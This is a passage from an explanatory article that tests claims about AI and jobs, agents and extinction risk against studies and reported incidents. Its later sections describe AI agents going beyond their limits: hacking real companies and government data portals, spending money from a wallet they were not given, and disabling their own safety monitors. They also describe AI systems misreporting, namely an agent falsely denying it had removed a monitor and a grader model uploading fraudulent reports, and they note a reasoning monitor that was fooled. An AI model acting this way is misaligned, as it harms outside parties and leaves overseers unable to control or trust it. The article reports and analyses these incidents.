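Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and the 8 points left after all three adjustments could be due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for a reason unrelated to AI. Or AI may be the cause, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

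The payroll data have other weaknesses. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical employers, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of their paper, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. The researchers also say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI has caused.

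An April 2026 paper by Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau offers some independent support, finding broadly similar patterns by age and industry in government records. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that records linking workers to employers are four to six months out of date and don't include occupations. Researchers can use them to see that banks hired fewer young people, but not whether those people would have been analysts or tellers.

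AI is a more plausible cause of the recent losses than of the first ones. According to SIEPR's review, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other possible causes, they found no notable decline in entry-level employment until 2024. By then, AI models were far more capable and many more firms were using them. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

### Why other studies find almost nothing

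Most studies that find no effect look at workers of all ages. In SIEPR's review, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, also found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations when he used the government's household survey in 2025. These results are compatible with the payroll study, which found no general decline either. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so even large losses among them hardly affect the total.

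The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing. Its dissimilarity index is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore an earlier mix. Suppose 50 of every 100 workers have office jobs, 30 work in shops and 20 in hospitals, and a few years later the numbers are 47, 30 and 23. Three workers would have to switch from hospital jobs to office jobs to restore the earlier mix, so the index is 3%.

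If AI were automating work on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should have fewer people. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* instead found broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but this began before AI was in wide use at work, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The Yale Budget Lab's June 2026 assessment again found no clear relationship between AI use and employment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

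An index of this kind could easily miss the losses among young workers. If a company stops hiring junior programmers and takes on the same number of experienced ones, its mix of occupations stays the same. The losses are also small overall, since the 11% fall among young workers in exposed jobs in the ADP sample comes to at most about 0.6% of all employees. The index is a good test of Affleck's version of the forecast, but it can't reliably detect the early stages of Amodei's.

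In 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, so they did not have to guess which jobs AI might affect. They linked the answers to administrative records. According to SIEPR's review, AI had changed these workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

This is probably the best evidence that using AI at work doesn't quickly lead to job loss. But the surveys came before AI agents were common in offices, and comparing workers who use AI with those who don't can miss people who were never hired. Denmark may also differ from the United States, though similar signs have appeared in at least one other country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for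 junior jobs.

The same report describes some fast effects on freelancers, who have no employer to keep them on when work is scarce. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

Surveys of employers mostly support Affleck's point that businesses adopt new technology slowly. According to a review by SIEPR, Census Bureau data show that only about 20% of US firms use AI. Only 5% report any effect on employment, and gains are as common as losses. Another study in the review found that firms grew by 10% in the two years after adopting AI. But growing firms are also more likely to buy new software, so AI may not have caused the growth.

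Job advertisements are another possible measure, but they vary a lot from month to month. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in advertisements between the most and least exposed occupations at 40% in July 2026 and 29% in September, so a forecaster on either side could have chosen the month that better supported their case.

### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first places where AI replaces workers, because much of the work consists of answering routine questions. Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. The company's quarterly figures go back to 2009, and the eight most recent quarters are the only ones in which employment was lower than a year earlier.

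Yet call centres in the Philippines are still hiring. The industry's association counted 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, according to *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026).

Both can be true because companies move call-centre work between countries. Suppose an American company has 1,000 agents in Ohio, and a chatbot takes over 30% of their calls. The company now needs only 700 agents, and it keeps 400 in Ohio and hires 300 in Manila. It employs 30% fewer agents overall, but employment in the Philippines has risen by 300.

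The available figures fit this story fairly well. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

AI may be helping the Philippines win call-centre work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. AI could therefore reduce the number of call-centre jobs worldwide while adding some in Manila.

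But moving work abroad can't be the whole explanation, because Revelio Labs also found that call-centre employment had stalled or fallen in middle-income countries, where other office work kept growing. The Philippines may be gaining jobs by taking business from other such countries. The two organisations may also be counting different people, since the Philippine total includes business process management, which is broader than call-centre work. Their figures also cover different periods, as the association's gain is for 2025 alone.

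Another reason not to treat headcount as a measure of paid work is that it can include people with no work to do. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) explains that Philippine employers can put staff on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without dismissing them. The American company TTEC has allegedly done this to at least 1,500 call-centre employees. Former employees blamed the loss of a client, Verizon, so the suspensions may have had nothing to do with AI.

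Growth is slowing in the Philippines too. The call-centre association expects employment to rise by 2.8% in 2026, down from 4% in 2025. The association for the wider outsourcing industry had predicted 2.5 million jobs by 2028. In July it cut that forecast to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The lower figure would be a drop from 1.9 million in 2025.

JC Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times column, thinks the cut partly corrected an ambitious target, since even 2.14 million would require growth of about 4% a year. He also points to American proposals to discourage companies from moving call-centre work abroad, which could make clients hesitate before the rules take effect.

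The effect of better tools on jobs in this industry varies. In one large call centre, an AI assistant helped agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, according to SIEPR's review. At that rate, 87 agents could do the work of 100. Whether the other 13 keep their jobs depends on demand, as in the earlier example of the lawyers. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30%, which could make beginners more attractive to hire or could equally persuade a manager to hire fewer of them.

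### What would confirm or refute the forecast

Affleck has a stronger case against the forecast he described, that AI would remove half of all white-collar jobs, than against the one Amodei made, which covered only entry-level jobs. If AI were on its way to removing half of all white-collar jobs, employment in the most exposed occupations should have started to fall, but by mid-2026 it had grown. SIEPR's review also leaves out "entry-level" when it cites Amodei. The omission matters a great deal because the evidence is most worrying for beginners.

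Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. Even 10% unemployment, the bottom of his range, would mean 17 million unemployed people in today's labour force, about 10 million more than in November 2026. There is no sign of such a rise in the current figures, but unemployment could stay low until 2028 and still reach 10% before May 2030. It rose that quickly during the financial crisis, from 5% in December 2007 to 10% in October 2009.

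His warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear is harder to check because there is no official count of those jobs. The closest substitute is employment among young workers in exposed occupations, which fell by 11% in the 43 months to June 2026. At that pace, it would be about 23% below its 2022 level by May 2030. To halve by then, it would have to fall more than three times as fast from now on.

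The shortfall compared with other young workers has been growing more quickly, from 15% to 19% in 11 months. At that rate, it would reach about 36% by the deadline. Neither projection reaches half, and both assume that AI caused the entire decline. Still, losing a quarter or a third of these jobs would be a serious problem for graduates, and would hardly support the claim that the warnings were propaganda.

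Cuts to junior jobs should show up first in recruitment. If a firm hires 100 graduates a year and promotes them after two years, it has 200 junior staff. If it starts hiring 50 a year instead, it will have 150 juniors after one year and 100 after two, without dismissing anyone. For junior jobs to halve this way by May 2030, firms throughout the economy would have to halve their graduate recruitment by about May 2028. Layoffs could produce the same result faster, but young workers have so far become less likely to leave or lose their jobs.

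If graduate hiring in exposed occupations is down by only a quarter in mid-2028 and unemployment is still around 5%, the forecast could come true only if the job market suddenly collapsed in the last two years of the forecast period. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab regularly updates the ADP figures, so the trend in young workers' employment will be visible well before mid-2028.

Unemployment of 10% wouldn't be enough to prove Amodei right, because an ordinary recession could also cause it. Unemployment would have to rise faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the others, and employment would have to fall most at the firms that use AI heavily. In the years since 2022, unemployment has not risen faster in the most exposed occupations.

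## Whether AI is just another form of computing

Affleck bases his reassurance about jobs and extinction on his claim that people who "actually see what it is" find that AI is "another form of computing". This is literally true, since AI is software running on chips. But it is reassuring only if AI resembles familiar computing, in which a program does what someone asks and then stops. InterPositive's editing models work roughly like that. Many of the AI agents of 2026 don't, and some broke into real organisations' computers that nobody had meant them to touch.

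### Tools and agents

A tool does one task when someone asks, while an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. People still set the goal and usually look at the result.

An agent typically combines a language model with a program that lets it act. Someone types a goal, and the model writes an action, such as opening a file. The program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which writes the next action. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or someone stops the process. A chatbot goes through this loop once to answer a simple question, while an agent may go through it thousands of times. Whether a model is a tool or an agent can therefore depend on the product it is used in.

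Suppose a director asks an editing tool to remove a stunt wire from a shot. The tool changes that part of the picture, and the director can see at once whether it worked. Now suppose the director tells an agent to get the whole sequence ready by Friday. The agent finds the footage and starts removing wires, but the disk fills up, so it deletes some old takes to make room. Nobody asked it to delete anything, and the director may not find out until the editor needs one of those takes. The agent doesn't have to be malicious to do this, because deleting the takes helps it meet the deadline.

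In security tests that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run without anyone stepping in, which is very different from a director checking a shot.

| System | What a person chooses | What the software chooses | When a person sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InterPositive's editing models | The shot and the change to make | How the new part of the picture looks | After each change |
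| A chatbot answering a question | The question | The content and wording of the answer | After each answer |
| Claude in Anthropic's security tests | The goal | Every action along the way | After 10 to 34 hours of work |

The systems also differ in range. InterPositive's models are small and do narrow jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that one general-purpose model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The model also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

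A thermostat also pursues a goal, but people don't worry about it because it can only turn the heating on or off, and its designer chose both actions. By contrast, nobody wrote a list of the things Claude could do in those security tests. The risk comes from software choosing its own actions and working for long periods between human checks, whether or not it has anything like desires.

Affleck said AI stops being a "terrifying alien" once people see it properly. Jakub Pachocki, who builds AI at OpenAI, has seen it more closely than most people. In his essay "An Alien Mind", on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

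### The plateau Affleck saw in January

Today's agents would be less worrying if agents weren't going to get much better. Affleck suggested something close to this in January 2026, when he told Rogan that progress was flattening and that the latest ChatGPT was only about 25% better for four times the cost.

Test scores since then don't look like a plateau. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, each marked either right or wrong. In the January 2025 paper that introduced it, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 later scored 53%, the highest at the time, despite refusing to answer 9% of the questions. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% in November 2026, though it could use tools during the exam, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

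Exam scores have to level off eventually because no model can score more than 100%, but unsolved research problems have no such ceiling. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. On his blog that month, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

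The problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas look almost identical, but the determinant is much easier to compute for bigger tables. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each definition involves more than two quintillion products, but a well-known shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Researchers had long suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and AI has now proved this.

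Affleck could be right about cost even though his conclusion was wrong. If every 25% improvement quadruples the cost, three of them make a model about twice as good for 64 times the money. That is a poor return, but progress continues as long as companies are willing to pay for it. Prices also haven't risen in step with ability. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for the previous version, although the price of using a model isn't a measure of what it cost to develop.

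"25% better" could also describe a model that goes from 8% to 10% on a test or one that goes from 80% to 100%. Affleck couldn't have known in January what AI would do in November. But he used the supposed plateau to make a claim about the future, and that claim proved wrong within a year.

### What a proof doesn't show about a screenplay

None of this shows that AI can write a good film. A computer can check a proof line by line, and examiners can mark an exam answer, so developers can have a model produce huge numbers of attempts and train it on the ones that work. No such check exists for whether a scene is moving, so AI could easily become superb at mathematics while still writing flat dialogue.

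The proofs count against the general form of Affleck's argument, that AI "by its nature" goes "to the mean". A proof that researchers had failed to find for more than 40 years isn't an average of the proofs they had already written. It may combine known techniques in a new way, but most proofs by people do that too.

Blind reading tests would be much better evidence about taste. Researchers could give one group of readers unlabeled scripts by professionals and by AI, and give another group the same scripts with labels. If the first group liked the AI scripts as much as the professional ones, Affleck would be wrong about the writing. If the second group rated the AI scripts lower than the first group did, he could still be right that people won't want to see the films.

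### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative. OpenAI called this the first known autonomous cyberattack by AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company then set up a public page for cases where its agents misbehaved. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure framework in September.

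*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request. In another, a model completed a test by spending money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In a third, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

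Ordinary software also does things its makers didn't intend. These cases are different because the models raised the problem in their written reasoning and went ahead anyway. In the hospital case, the model repeatedly questioned whether the download was ethical. In the wallet case, the model questioned whether it had permission and later described the money as "effectively abandoned". Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model, but a passive tool would not need to argue against its own objections.

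Yoshua Bengio thinks training may have taught OpenAI's agents to behave like this. When an automated grader doesn't detect that a model has cheated, the model is rewarded for the result and becomes more likely to cheat again. The hospital case fits that explanation fairly well, because the grader didn't consistently flag the agent's behaviour. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation.

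The incident with the largest political consequences was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June. The agent accessed "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. OpenAI didn't name the government website in the hospital case, so it is unclear whether the two were separate incidents. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Emails and texts later revealed delays in Canberra as well, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

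*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor". His government plans a dedicated AI regulator, and a review it commissioned suggested making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. This offence would be closer to the laws on dangerous dogs, which hold owners responsible for what their animals do, than to the law on misusing a tool, under which liability depends mainly on what the user intended.

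### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's cases all happened in tests of its models' hacking skills. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a computer in a made-up scenario. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
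- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying to abandon the task and finding that it couldn't.

The testers told the models to hack something and gave them false information about where they were. In July, Anthropic treated this roughly as a defence of the models and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it changed its mind after a fuller investigation. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers re-ran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence, it mostly behaved the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic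 now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Such behaviour was rare. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of security tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the situation with a task that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. A low overall rate is therefore not very reassuring, because it mostly reflects how rarely models face situations that provoke the behaviour.

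Two newer models behaved badly in about 30% of the same kind of tests. This is an improvement, though Anthropic cautions that they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, or make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

### The milder readings

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases from that month. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it took this to cover the alerts too. Another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it hadn't.

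OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to do what they were asked. It did not class the two cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Over-persistence would explain the alerts well, since a very literal-minded employee might make the same mistake, but it would explain the false denial less well because the denial didn't help with the task. Language models do, however, also make false statements about their own work by accident. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

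Some of Anthropic's findings were reassuring. Its models never tried to hide evidence of their actions or to work with other agents, and they never pursued anything beyond the exercise. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are in place. However, in later questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

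Unlike the agents in Anthropic's four incidents, some agents have deceived people. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. The catalogue collects only cases of misbehaviour, so these numbers can't show how often agents deceive people.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for disclosing its agents' failures and for pausing internal deployment while it built new safeguards. But he thought the industry had grown too used to such failures. He complained of "a missing mood" and wrote that "we have become numb to all this".

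### From broken rules to extinction

The incidents are good evidence that not all AI is a passive tool. They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. For that to happen, AI would have to become far more capable than today's agents and keep pursuing something harmful even when people tried to stop it. Safeguards would also have to fail, and the AI would need some means of killing nearly everyone.

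The past year's progress makes the first step more plausible than Affleck assumed in January, but it remains uncertain because proving theorems and controlling events in the world take different abilities.

The evidence on the second step is mixed. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, but this is only limited reassurance because the paperclip machine in Bostrom's story has none either. It is more reassuring that Anthropic's internal model stopped when it realised its targets were real, and that Mythos 5 eventually stopped too when researchers left it no doubt that its targets were real, whereas Bostrom's machine would have continued. But the internal model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran the episode.

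Safeguards have a mixed record so far. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Both companies also took months to discover some of their cases. More capable systems could be harder to catch, but monitoring could also improve, and nobody knows which will improve faster.

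The incidents provide almost no evidence about the last step. Stealing data and deleting records can do serious damage, but they are very far from killing eight billion people.

People who agree about every incident can therefore disagree widely about the danger. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the overall risk is about 66%. At 50% each, it falls to about 6%, and at 20%, to about 0.2%. The median answer of 5% in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers corresponds to about a 47% chance at each step. Affleck's "that's not going to happen" is justified only if at least one step is nearly impossible or several are very unlikely.
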